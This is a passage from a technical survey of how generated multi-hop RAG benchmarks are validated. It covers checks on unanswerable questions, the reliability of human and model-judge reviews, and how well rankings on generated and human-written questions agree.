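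A failure after deletion also doesn't prove that the solver followed the intended path. In the concert hall example, a solver could collect both birthplaces first and then use the register only to rule out the inspector. It would need every fact, and so have a perfect BNR, but it would use the facts in a different order. For most benchmarks this is harmless, since the solver still has to combine the documents. It matters if the builder wants to score the reasoning steps as well as the answer.

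## Questions meant to have no answer in the documents

Users also ask RAG systems questions that the documents can't answer, and the system should then decline instead of inventing an answer. Some benchmarks test this by including such questions and counting a refusal as correct.

To show that a question has no answer, a builder has to rule out every document in the collection and every combination of documents, whereas pointing to documents A and B is enough to show that the footbridge question has one. Suppose the archive lacks document B, but a staff newsletter mentions that Moe was born in Tromsø. If the builder overlooks the newsletter, the benchmark penalizes a system that finds it and answers correctly.

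Confirming that a question has no answer is easier when the solver receives a fixed set of texts. Each unanswerable question in MuSiQue comes with 20 paragraphs, which a person can read in full. A RAG collection may have millions of passages, so the builder has to rely on a search, which can miss the passage that holds the answer. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) re-examined 800 questions that two older datasets had labeled unanswerable. Wikipedia contained the answers to some of them, but Google Search had not returned the right article.

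*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a test of how models interpret missing facts, counts a missing fact as support for a negative answer only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. Otherwise the right label is "unknown". By this rule, a verifier that has read only ten passages from a large collection can't certify that the collection has no answer.

### How CRUMQs are made

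The CRUMQs of Liu and colleagues, which scored low on disconnected reasoning in an earlier section, are multi-hop questions that a given collection should not be able to answer. The pipeline works as follows:

1. A model extracts topics from the user requests that come with the collection and from the documents relevant to them.
2. For each topic, the pipeline gathers the 200 most closely related recent articles from Google News, PubMed and four preprint servers.
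3. It cuts the inside documents and outside articles into chunks of 1,024 tokens and forms groups of two to six chunks, with at least one outside chunk in each.
4. A model writes up to ten questions with answers from each group, using facts from several chunks.
5. The pipeline uses each question to retrieve the ten most relevant chunks from the original collection. A model judges whether they answer the question, and the pipeline drops it if they do.
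6. A model works out the answer with the inside and outside documents available, counts the hops and rates the question's quality.

Liu and colleagues call a question fully unanswerable if all the chunks in its group come from outside the collection, and partially unanswerable if only some do. The footbridge question would be partially unanswerable if document A were in the archive and document B were a recent news article. A system could then find the designer but would have to detect that her birthplace was missing.

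The 3,048 questions cover two public RAG collections. Llama 3.3 70B both wrote and checked them, so the check may have missed the model's own mistakes. Liu and colleagues reviewed some of the questions by hand but don't report an error rate.

In step 6, the pipeline keeps a question only if all six of its quality ratings are at least 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. One rating is for whether the original collection is sufficient by itself, so a fully unanswerable question should score 0 and be discarded. Presumably the scale is reversed for this rating, but the paper doesn't mention it.

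### What a top-ten search can establish

The search in step 5 comes from *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024), which used it for simpler questions based on single news articles. Its pipeline checks each retrieved chunk separately. That isn't enough for a multi-hop question, because two documents together can answer it even if neither does alone. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether their model checks the ten chunks together.

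Peng and colleagues reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two collections and found that 92% fitted their intended category. The reviewers checked each request and its accompanying explanation against the category's definition, so the 92% figure doesn't show that the answers were missing from the collections.

If the ten chunks returned by a top-ten search contain the answer, the builder knows that the question is answerable and can drop it. Not finding the answer there is much weaker evidence that the question is unanswerable, because the answer may be in a chunk that the search didn't return.

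The check is also weakest for bridge questions. Even if documents A and B are both in the archive, a search using the footbridge question's wording may miss document B. The verifier then correctly classifies the retrieved text as not answering the question, and the pipeline labels an answerable question as unanswerable.

Retrieval results in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* suggest how often this could happen. With five chunks per question, the standard setup found 54% of the gold evidence for MuSiQue's own questions, and the best embedding model found 77%. If a search finds each of two required passages independently at these rates, it finds both for only 29% of two-hop questions with the standard setup and 60% with the best model. Retrieving ten chunks would improve these figures by an unknown amount.

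The effect on the benchmark depends on how many drafts have an answer in the collection. For example, if 200 of 1,000 drafts have one and the search finds the necessary text for 60% of those, the pipeline removes 120 and keeps 80, so 9% of the 880 remaining questions have the wrong label. If the search finds the text for only 29%, the share with the wrong label is 15%.

A builder can estimate how often the check misses an answer by running the same search and judge on multi-hop questions known to be answerable, then calculating the share it marks as unanswerable. This estimate is rough, since answers to the new questions may be easier or harder to find.

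### Correct answers that should have been refusals

Liu and colleagues tested RAG systems built on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The systems had access only to the original collection. According to a model judge, they still gave the reference answer to 12% to 19% of the CRUMQs and 26% to 39% of the questions made with Peng and colleagues' method.

Liu and colleagues attribute these correct answers to the models' memory. That is plausible for some of them, because a recent article can repeat facts that a model learned long ago, as when a new review summarizes ten years of research. But the tested systems also used a different search from the verifier's, so they may have found passages containing the answer that the verifier did not retrieve. A closed-book filter would address remembered answers, while missed passages would require a better search of the collection.

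To tell them apart, a builder can read the passages that the system retrieved before each correct answer. If the passages support the answer, the question is mislabeled. If they don't, the answer came from the model's training data or from a guess. Liu and colleagues don't report such a breakdown, so it's unclear how much of the 12% to 19% comes from mislabeled questions.

The lower figure for CRUMQs isn't clear evidence of better verification either, because these questions are hard even when a model has all the evidence, as an earlier section showed. Some models may have remembered the missing fact or found it in the collection but failed to combine it with the other facts.

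### DeclineCraft's dated collection

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, October 2026) has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. Its document collection consists of 2,642 Minecraft Wiki pages as they stood on March 31, 2025. The unanswerable questions use facts from 170 pages created after that date. Using later pages made it more likely, before any search, that the collection lacked the answers.

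One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on this item until July 2025. The older pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, so a system can find closely related text that doesn't answer the question. The same method of checking that an answer is absent would also work for multi-hop questions, although these questions aren't built that way.

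A new page can restate an old fact, so the date alone did not show that a question was unanswerable from the old pages. When Thakur and colleagues compared three models as question writers, the verifier rejected 17% to 20% of the unanswerable drafts because the old pages already contained the fact, even though the models had been told to list only facts missing from the three most similar old passages.

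For the final benchmark, Qwen3.5 122B wrote the questions and a model from another family, Gemma 4 31B, checked them. Gemma read ten passages retrieved with the question and ten retrieved with the target fact. Because the fact includes the answer, searching for it can find passages that a search on the question might miss. In the footbridge example, a search for "Ingrid Moe was born in Tromsø" should find document B or the staff newsletter. Anyone building multi-hop questions can run this search for each hop that is supposed to be missing.

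Thakur and colleagues then reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand. They replaced 21 malformed ones, such as a question about a creeper (a Minecraft monster) wielding a diamond sword, and found none with an answer in the old pages. Together, the dates, the two kinds of search and the manual review give much stronger evidence than a single top-ten search that the pages lack the answers, but they don't prove it.

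### Wording that reveals the label

Including answerable questions prevents a system from getting a perfect score by declining everything. For example, Trust-Align 3B, a model trained to abstain, correctly declined 89.3% of DeclineCraft's unanswerable questions but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

Mixing answerable and unanswerable questions works only if the wording doesn't reveal which are which. The same pipeline therefore writes both kinds, and a filter removes questions that contain cues such as "new", "recently", a month or a year. The writer model's prompt omits the list of forbidden words, because including it made the two kinds easier to tell apart.

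Thakur and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize unanswerable questions from their words. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.57 when all words from page titles were removed. It was 0.80 on the full text, mainly because the unanswerable questions name new items. The phrasing therefore reveals little about whether a question is answerable, but a system could still do fairly well by declining to answer whenever a question contains an unfamiliar name.

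### Guesses and denials

DeclineCraft suggests a third explanation for the correct answers to CRUMQs, which is that models may have guessed them. Without retrieval, the model families that Thakur and colleagues tested scored between 7.6% and 19.8% on the unanswerable questions, with half credit for partly correct answers. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, although its training data ends in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed. It can't have remembered the answers, so it must have guessed them, probably by extending older game rules to new items. Some game rules are easy to guess, so the rate may be different for news and research articles. But a score in this range doesn't by itself show that a model remembers the answers.

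A refusal can also be wrong. Qwen3 32B, when asked about copper horse armor, replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as a correct abstention, because the model has no grounds for concluding that the item doesn't exist. A benchmark builder makes the same mistake by treating ten passages as the whole collection.

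Averaged over 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, correct abstentions rose from 17.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with a single search. They fell to 46.4% when the models could request two more rounds of searching, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. This is a particular risk for multi-hop systems, which often search in rounds. After one search, for example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube. After further searches, it found a page on the Magma Cube and answered as if the two were the same. The extra text may be part of the cause, because retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also reduced abstentions.

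### Supplying only irrelevant passages

TRIAD takes questions that the collection can answer, skips the search, and gives the solver five passages that a model has labeled irrelevant. The answer then only has to be missing from those five passages, not from the whole collection. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* explains that checking the entire collection "would require substantial additional effort".

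The table shows how often each model recognized that the passages were insufficient. A correct answer from memory counted as a failure.

| Model | HotpotQA documents | MuSiQue documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.8% | 93.8% |

These rates are far higher than DeclineCraft's, but TRIAD requires an answer based on the supplied passages, while DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory. Thakur and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that allowed only the supplied context, with one retrieved passage per question. Models then declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. Many of those refusals were reasonable, since the search had found the right passage for only 46% of the answerable questions. Still, a high detection rate is hard to interpret without the refusal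 rate on questions that the supplied passages do answer.

TRIAD's test is also easy by the standards of multi-hop benchmarks because none of the five passages supplies any part of the chain. A harder version would include document A and leave out document B, so the solver could complete the first hop but not the second. TRIAD's design allows for one partly relevant passage, but the reported test used only irrelevant ones. Because the test skips retrieval, it can't show whether a whole RAG system would decline to answer after its own search.

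### Collections with known gaps

Another option is to write the documents as well as the questions. *RECTIFY* (2026), a tool for diagnosing and repairing RAG systems, uses 30 short documents about ten fictional companies and their associates. Of its 100 questions, 16 have no answer in the documents. A person can confirm this by reading all 30 documents. However, only four of the 16 are multi-hop, which is too few to measure how well a system handles unanswerable multi-hop questions.

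*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* also includes questions that its documents don't answer, to catch systems that invent answers from superficially related documents. Its artificial archive is far too large for a person to read. A language model writing that many documents can add facts that nobody planned, so the archive still needs to be searched for unintended answers.

In its criticism of CRUMQs, *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* points out that a company testing a system on its own files may not find outside articles on the same subjects. The company could instead remove some documents before building the search index and write questions that depend on them. But the remaining files may repeat the removed facts, as the financial filings in *RARE* often did, so the company would have to search for each removed fact in several wordings before labeling a question unanswerable.

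## Review by people and by model judges

Most pipelines end with a review, in which people or language models read the questions that passed the automatic checks. Reviewers can notice faults that those checks don't cover, such as an answer that doesn't fit the question. But the share of questions they accept depends heavily on what the builder asks them to check.

People reviewed the questions in TRIAD and WebDetective, both described earlier, and in two benchmarks for AI agents, *VAKRA* and *AgentHop*. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to merge simple questions about databases and documents into longer ones. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to write multiple-choice questions about computer science papers, and the agent has to find these papers by following citations from a starting paper.

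| Study | Questions reviewed | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* | 100 based on HotpotQA's documents, 100 on MuSiQue's | Four criteria, each reported separately | About 90% answerable; 92% and 98% correct; 91% and 85% multi-hop; 92% and 92% unambiguous |
| *Demystifying Deep Search* (WebDetective) | About 450 | General knowledge isn't enough, the evidence establishes the answer, and the wording gives no hints | About 200 accepted (44%) |
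| Naik and colleagues, databases only | 60 | Average above 3 on four scales from 1 to 4 | 87% high quality |
| Naik and colleagues, databases and documents | 60 | Average above 3 on up to six such scales | 96% high quality |
| Park and colleagues | 1,078 | The question is clear, the papers support the answer, and the evidence labels are right | 116 flagged (11%), of which 35 removed (3%) |

### Why the rates can't be compared

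WebDetective has by far the lowest acceptance rate, although its automatic checks had already tested every piece of evidence by removing it. Its reviewers then rejected questions whose wording hinted at the reasoning path. Nearly every ordinary bridge question contains such a hint, and the other three studies don't count it as a fault.

Naik and colleagues' threshold is much more lenient, because a high score on one scale can make up for a low score on another. A database question that contains its own answer scores 1 on the answer leakage scale, but if it scores 4 on the other three scales, it averages 3.25 and counts as high quality. None of the scales measures whether a question needs more than one step. The questions that draw on both databases and documents average only 1.34 tool calls, so many of them need just one.

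TRIAD's percentages look high partly because it reports each criterion separately, while a valid question has to meet all of them. If no question failed more than one criterion, 75% of the HotpotQA sample would be correct, multi-hop and unambiguous. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, 91% would be. For the MuSiQue sample, the range is 75% to 85%.

A single audit can also produce two different pass rates. In AgentHop, 89% of the questions pass if every flagged question counts as a failure. The lead author reviewed the 116 flagged questions and kept 81, which raises the pass rate to 97%.

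The AgentHop review was also not very independent. The seven auditors were graduate students from the authors' own research group, and each question had only one auditor. They worked from a sheet in which GPT-5.4, the model that wrote the questions, had split each reference answer into separate claims and checked them against the papers. The sheet saved time, and the median review took 88 seconds. But an auditor who sees that a model has already confirmed a claim may not check it carefully.

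The auditors appear to have missed some errors. Their tasks included checking the labels that identify which section of a paper contains the evidence. A further check raised doubts about 72 of these labels, and the lead author found that 22 named the wrong section outright. Park and colleagues had to drop five more questions, for reasons such as a cited passage that nobody could find.

WebDetective's two reviewers were researchers with experience in language processing. They spent two to three minutes on each question and about 20 hours in total, enough for roughly one review per question. The paper doesn't report how often the two agreed.

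Naik and colleagues had three annotators score every question. The annotators agreed on 77% of the scores in one setting and 90% in the other, but six of the ten scales had a kappa below 0.02. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. It can be near zero despite high raw agreement when almost every question gets the top score. When one annotator did give a low score, the others usually didn't. The questions may well be good, but this study gives little evidence that the annotators could recognize a bad one.

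The annotators also saw the simple questions that made up each merged question, the intended tool calls and the final answer. This information makes it easy to check that the intended path works, but it makes people less likely to look for a shorter one.

### Good questions that a filter rejects

Estimating how many good questions a filter has thrown away requires reviewing rejected questions as well as accepted ones. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* also examined 20 rejections from each collection and found that 17 of the HotpotQA rejections (85%) and 18 of the MuSiQue rejections (90%) were justified. The authors deliberately made the checker strict and accepted that it would discard some good questions.

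The paper calls the remaining 10% to 15% the "false rejection rate", but this is the share of rejections that were wrong. A benchmark builder may care more about the share of good drafts that the filter rejects. For the HotpotQA documents, 15% of the 232 rejections is about 35 drafts. Between 75% and 91% of the 481 accepted questions met the three criteria above, so the filter rejected roughly 7% to 9% of the good drafts. For the MuSiQue documents, the same calculation gives 6% to 7%. Some of these drafts may have been accepted after revision, since the teacher could rewrite a question once.

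These estimates are rough because each is based on only 20 rejections. Finding that 17 of 20 were justified is compatible with a true rate from 64% to 95%.

AgentHop removed 35 questions after its auditors found faults in them. In 12 cases, the software had failed to extract the text of a paper properly. Six questions were trivial, six had an answer that didn't address the question, and five had other faults. The remaining six had a weak chain, for example because one of two papers was enough to answer the question. This low number isn't good evidence that shortcuts are rare, because none of the auditors' three main criteria covered them.

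### What a sample of 100 can show

Reviews of 100 questions are common, but their results are less precise than they look. Shen and colleagues checked 100 of HopWeaver's reasoning paths by hand and found 92 correct. If the sample was random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct paths in the whole set is about 85% to 96%.

The interval looks even wider as an error rate, because between 4% and 15% of the paths could be faulty. In an earlier example, a benchmark with 4% wrong answers ranked two solvers correctly, while one with 12% ranked them in the wrong order. Finding eight faults in a sample of 100 isn't enough to distinguish between these two cases.

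It also can't show whether TRIAD's questions are better on one collection than on the other. The multi-hop rate was 91% on the HotpotQA documents and 85% on the MuSiQue documents, but the interval for the difference runs from 3 points in favor of MuSiQue to 15 points in favor of HotpotQA. To estimate a rate of about 92% to within three points, a builder has to review about 310 questions. Even if reviewers found no faults in 100 questions, as many as 3% of the full set could still be faulty.

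These ranges account only for sampling error. They don't account for faults that the reviewers missed, or for checks that measure a different property from the intended one. For example, confirming that a reasoning path is correct shows that the evidence leads to the answer, but not that a solver needs all of the evidence.

### Why people wrote the FRAMES questions

The rates so far describe questions that had already passed automatic checks. In *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2025) report what people found when they checked a model's questions directly. Their benchmark, FRAMES, tests how well RAG systems combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. They first tried to generate its questions by giving a strong language model several articles and asking for questions that needed all of them.

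The questions were coherent, but more than 30% of the output contained invented questions or answers. The model also struggled to write questions that strictly needed more than four articles. After people removed the invented material, the same model answered only about 32% of the remaining questions correctly.

Krishna and colleagues concluded that the generated questions needed too much manual cleaning to serve as the final test set, but that the instructions had produced difficult questions. They therefore gave the core of those instructions to experienced human question writers, who wrote the 824 questions in FRAMES. Each question takes between two and 15 articles to answer.

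This is good evidence against using a model's drafts unchecked, but weaker evidence against generating questions with a model at all. The attempt relied on one prompt and didn't include the automatic filters that later pipelines use. The strongest models at the time were also much weaker than today's, so the 30% figure may be too high for a current teacher model. Wrong reference answers also lower a score, so the 32% accuracy doesn't show that the questions were hard unless the cleaning removed the faulty ones.

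People wrote the FRAMES questions, but the questions still needed checking. When annotators rechecked them three months later, they removed 5.5% because the answers were no longer correct. They also added dates to questions whose answers could change, and removed yes-or-no questions because a model could guess the answers.

### Judged and measured need for evidence

Model judges can review far more questions than people can. Shen and colleagues used five: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each judge decided whether a question required information from one document to make use of another, and whether no single document gave the answer. The judges classified 96.4% of HopWeaver's bridge questions as multi-hop when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the teacher, compared with 92.8% of comparable questions from each of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and 91.2% of MuSiQue's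 two-hop questions.

The MuSiQue figure seems to conflict with the deletion tests of Tao and colleagues, where the average BNR on MuSiQue was 27.4%. A BNR is an average over deletions and not a share of questions, but it does limit how many questions can need every piece of evidence. Such a question contributes 100% to the average, and no question contributes less than zero. So of the questions that the solvers answered correctly, at most 27.4% on average can have needed every piece.

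Both results can be right, because judges assess what answering a question appears to require, while deletion measures what a particular solver needs. For example, a judge will correctly label the earlier question about the Sydney Opera House's designer as multi-hop, but a solver that remembers the answer has a BNR of zero on it.

A judge given only the gold evidence can't detect shortcuts that depend on the other texts the solver receives. The two studies also used different samples, since Tao and colleagues included three-hop and four-hop questions.

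HopWeaver's questions show a similar gap. GPT-4o answered 29 of 100 bridge questions without any documents, even though the judges called nearly all such questions multi-hop. Shen and colleagues don't report a deletion test, so HopWeaver's higher judge score doesn't show that solvers depend more on its evidence than on MuSiQue's.

Differing definitions don't explain everything, though. Min and colleagues sorted 100 HotpotQA bridge questions by hand and found that 34 needed only one paragraph, because they had a redundant condition or just one hop. These questions should fail the judges' own criterion, since a single document gives the answer, yet the judges rejected only 7.2% of HotpotQA's bridge questions. The samples differ, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The judges may be treating a question as multi-hop whenever it mentions facts from two documents, even if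 one is unnecessary.

WebDetective shows the opposite disagreement. People rejected more than half of its questions, although all of them had passed a deletion test with one strong model. A solver can fail when a piece of text is removed even if the full evidence doesn't properly establish the answer.

The judges also rated quality from 1 to 5, and HopWeaver's bridge questions averaged 4.27, compared with 3.78 for MuSiQue's. One of the ten criteria, "Reasoning Path Guidance", rewards questions that clearly guide multi-step reasoning. WebDetective's reviewers treated such guidance as a reason to reject a question. A high score from HopWeaver's judges is therefore partly a sign that the question tells the solver what to do.

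### Judges chosen for consistency

Shen and colleagues chose their judges mainly for self-consistency, meaning that a model gives the same scores when it rates the same question again. They argue that agreement with people is a poor standard because people often disagree with one another. They cite Krippendorff's alpha values of 0.33 for ratings of chatbot conversations and 0.08 for ratings of translations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People also get tired and have preferences unrelated to quality, and a judge trained to match their ratings might copy these biases.

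Testing a judge's consistency is reasonable, because if its scores change from one run to the next, a builder can't tell whether a change to the pipeline has improved the questions. But consistent scores can still be wrong. A judge that called every question multi-hop would be consistent, but it wouldn't filter out any single-hop questions.

The chosen judges weren't especially consistent either. Shen and colleagues had each candidate model rate 100 questions five times at temperature 0, the setting that minimizes randomness. GPT-4o's kappa across its five runs was 0.45. Three people who judged pairs of HopWeaver questions had a kappa of 0.46, although they were choosing the better question in each pair, not giving scores.

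Averaging five judges reduces random variation but not errors they share. In Kohli's experiment, described earlier, nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. One of HopWeaver's judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is from the same family as the teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The larger sample of 500 questions doesn't reduce shared errors either.

Shen and colleagues compared the judges with people. Three master's students in computer science chose the better question in each of 50 pairs. All three agreed with the judges on 31 pairs, and two of the three agreed on another 16, so the majority matched the judges 94% of the time.

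However, the judge scores of the two questions in every pair differed by more than 0.3 points. The result shows that the judges can rank clearly different questions, but not that they can rank similar ones. HopWeaver's average lead over HotpotQA on bridge questions is only 0.04 points. The students also didn't decide separately whether each question was multi-hop, so their choices don't confirm the 96.4% figure.

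A more direct test would be to give the judges questions with known faults. A builder could use the HotpotQA questions that Min and colleagues sorted by hand, or add a sentence to document B that names Ingrid Moe as the footbridge's designer. The share of these questions that the judges accept is the error rate needed to estimate how many invalid questions remain after filtering.

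## Comparisons with human-written benchmarks

A benchmark builder often wants to know which of several systems is best. Questions with some faults could still show this if they rank systems in the same order as good human-written questions, and questions that pass every check could still lead to the wrong choice. Several studies have therefore run the same systems on generated and human-written questions and compared the results. Most used questions that need only one text, so they are indirect evidence about multi-hop benchmarks.

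### How to compare two rankings

Suppose a builder tests four RAG systems on both kinds of question and gets these scores:

| System | Human-written questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| W | 60% | 85% |
| X | 55% | 88% |
| Y | 50% | 80% |
| Z | 40% | 75% |

Kendall's tau compares the systems two at a time. Of the six pairs that four systems make, five are in the same order on both sets and one, W and X, is reversed. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs, so here it is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

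Two other measures are common. Spearman's correlation compares each system's position in the two rankings and gives 0.80 here. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and gives 0.89. Different measures can therefore produce quite different figures from the same data.

None of the three measures reflects that the generated questions are much easier, because subtracting 25 points from every score on those questions would leave all three unchanged. They also don't give extra weight to the top of the ranking, where one swap in this example is enough to make the builder choose the wrong system.

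When only four systems are compared, their rankings on generated and human-written questions can also agree by chance. A random ranking would have a Kendall's tau of at least 0.67 with the human-written benchmark's ranking about 17% of the time.

### Choosing retrieval settings and choosing language models

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compares synthetic questions with human-written ones on four datasets, two public ones based on Wikipedia and two from the software company Pegasystems. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions for each dataset, each from a single document, and the researchers deliberately didn't filter them. Each dataset also had 94 to 100 human-written questions.

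The first experiment kept the language model fixed and varied the search, which retrieved one chunk, five chunks, ten chunks, or ten with no minimum similarity. Averaged over the four datasets, tau was 0.84 when answers were scored with BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with the reference answer, and 0.67 with two other measures of similarity to the reference.

This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding. Retrieving more text generally raised scores on both kinds of question, so almost any reasonable question set might produce a similar ranking. The experiment doesn't show whether generated questions can be used to identify the better of two search methods that return the same amount of text.

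Generated and human-written questions hardly agreed on context precision, which rewards a system for placing relevant chunks first (average tau 0.08). Every setting did well on the generated questions because the top chunk was usually enough to answer them. The one-chunk setting did clearly worse on most of the human-written sets, a weakness that a builder relying on the generated questions would have missed.

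The second experiment kept the search fixed and compared five language models, or four on one dataset. The rankings now differed widely, and some values of tau were negative. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were simpler and more specific, and that their style may have favored GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested. Some of the disagreement appeared on measures that don't use a reference answer, so differences in the questions alone can change the order.

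Two other causes are possible. A set of 100 questions may be too small to separate similar models reliably. Experts produced the "human" answers in the company datasets by editing the output of the company's own AI assistants, so the ranking based on those datasets may favor models that write like those assistants.

### High correlations on closed-book questions

Two larger replications report much better agreement between language model rankings, but in both the solvers answered closed-book, so the replications compare two tests of what models remember.

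Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, tested 13 models. Their pipeline splits a document into chunks, has a teacher model list the topics in each chunk, and writes one question per topic. They applied it to 100 texts from each of 12 datasets, including HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The human-written questions in those three datasets are multi-hop, but each generated question comes from a single chunk and doesn't have to be multi-hop.

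With questions from a mix of five teachers, the Spearman correlation between the two model rankings was 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and 0.61 for open-ended ones. The Pearson correlations between accuracies were 0.74 and 0.72, respectively. Majurski and Matuszek conclude that the format doesn't change their findings, but the drop in rank correlation would matter to anyone choosing a model, and most multi-hop benchmarks use open-ended questions.

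The results also depended heavily on the teacher:

| Teacher model | Rank correlation, multiple choice | Rank correlation, open-ended | Accuracy correlation, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

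GPT-4.1 mini wrote multiple-choice questions so easy that every model scored near 100%, so the scores barely distinguished the models. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the questions were easy because they were long, since extra detail can help a solver recall the answer. This resembles the specification hints that weaken some multi-hop questions. The table also shows that a stronger model isn't always better at writing questions, since GPT-4.1 did worse than the much smaller Gemma 3 27B.

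A generated benchmark can rank models much as the original does even when some of its questions are faulty. When the same researchers used textbooks to replicate six subjects of MMLU-Pro, the rank correlation with the original was 0.83. They checked 120 of the generated questions by hand and found nine faulty.

In *YourBench*, Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025) generated multiple-choice questions on seven MMLU subjects from Wikipedia pages, for under $15 in total, and tested eight models on them. They report that ranking the models by average score across the subjects gave the same order as on MMLU, a perfect rank correlation.

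The perfect agreement between the rankings was partly luck. On the generated questions, the models in second, third and fourth place scored within 0.6 points of one another, whereas on MMLU their scores spanned almost 6 points. The published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.9 points in each average, so another sample of questions could easily have changed the order. The eight models also ranged from Llama 2 7B to Qwen2.5 72B, and models that differ this much are easier to rank than the similar models a builder is likely to be choosing between.

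Shashidhar and colleagues also compared the 56 scores for individual models and subjects, and the rank correlation fell to 0.30. The drop mostly reflects changes in the difficulty of each subject, so it is less of a problem than it looks. The models' average score fell from 83% to 48% in social science but rose from 66% to 73% in anatomy. Within social science, the two rankings of models still have a correlation of 0.88.

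In social science, seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52% on the generated questions, compared with between 80% and 92% on MMLU. This fall is a concern because many of the reference answers may be wrong. The new questions may instead be harder, and rank correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Valid questions that are easier

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) recreated parts of two human-written datasets: CondaQA, which tests understanding of what negated statements imply, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. Each question concerns a single passage, so neither dataset is multi-hop in the sense of linking documents. They checked validity before comparing scores.

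GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions for each passage, and the pipeline kept the first that passed a series of filters. The DROP filters, for example, rejected questions that needed outside knowledge or joined several questions into one. Early prompts without filters produced valid questions 37.5% of the time for CondaQA and 25% for DROP. With the final prompts and filters, 72.8% of 114 CondaQA questions and 88.7% of a sample of 100 DROP questions were valid, according to one of the researchers.

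The DROP pipeline had scored 100% on the 16 questions used to develop it. A prompt adjusted until its results on a small sample look perfect will therefore probably do worse on a larger one.

The researchers then asked 16 specialists in language processing to compare generated and human-written questions. The specialists judged the generated questions valid slightly more often than the human-written ones, 65% against 58% for CondaQA and 81% against 78% for DROP.

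To test difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept only valid questions on which at least two of three people gave the same answer. This left 59 generated questions for CondaQA and 66 for DROP. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and F1 for DROP.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
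| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moved from last place on the human-written questions to first on the generated ones, and tau between the two rankings is −0.2. On DROP, the two rankings were the same, so tau is 1.

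Gill and colleagues conclude that generated questions can't reliably replace human ones, even for comparing models. The CondaQA result supports this, but not strongly. With 59 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the five models' scores on the generated set span only 8 points, so chance could account for much of the reordering. The ranking also changed under a stricter measure, which requires a model to answer a question correctly for all four versions of its passage. Llama 3.3 fell from first to last, although only 44 generated questions were suitable for this test.

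The generated DROP questions may look easier partly because the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that sample but 83.1 on 1,000 other DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated set. Requiring people to agree on the answers may also have removed some of the harder generated questions. For CondaQA, the human-written sample was about as hard as the full dataset for the two models tested on both, so the higher scores on the generated questions are easier to interpret.

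Automatic filters may make a set easier. Gill and colleagues suggest that breaking the writing task into small, checkable steps may have improved validity but made the questions less difficult. Filters can also change how systems rank, as described earlier for closed-book filtering, so a builder should compare systems on the questions before and after filtering.

### TRIAD's seven setups

The comparison in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* is more relevant here because its generated questions are meant to be multi-hop. The paper tested seven RAG setups on generated questions and on 600 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The standard setup turned text into vectors with the embedding model BGE-small, retrieved five chunks and answered with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The other six each changed one component. Three used a different embedding model, two used a different language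 model, and one retrieved three chunks.

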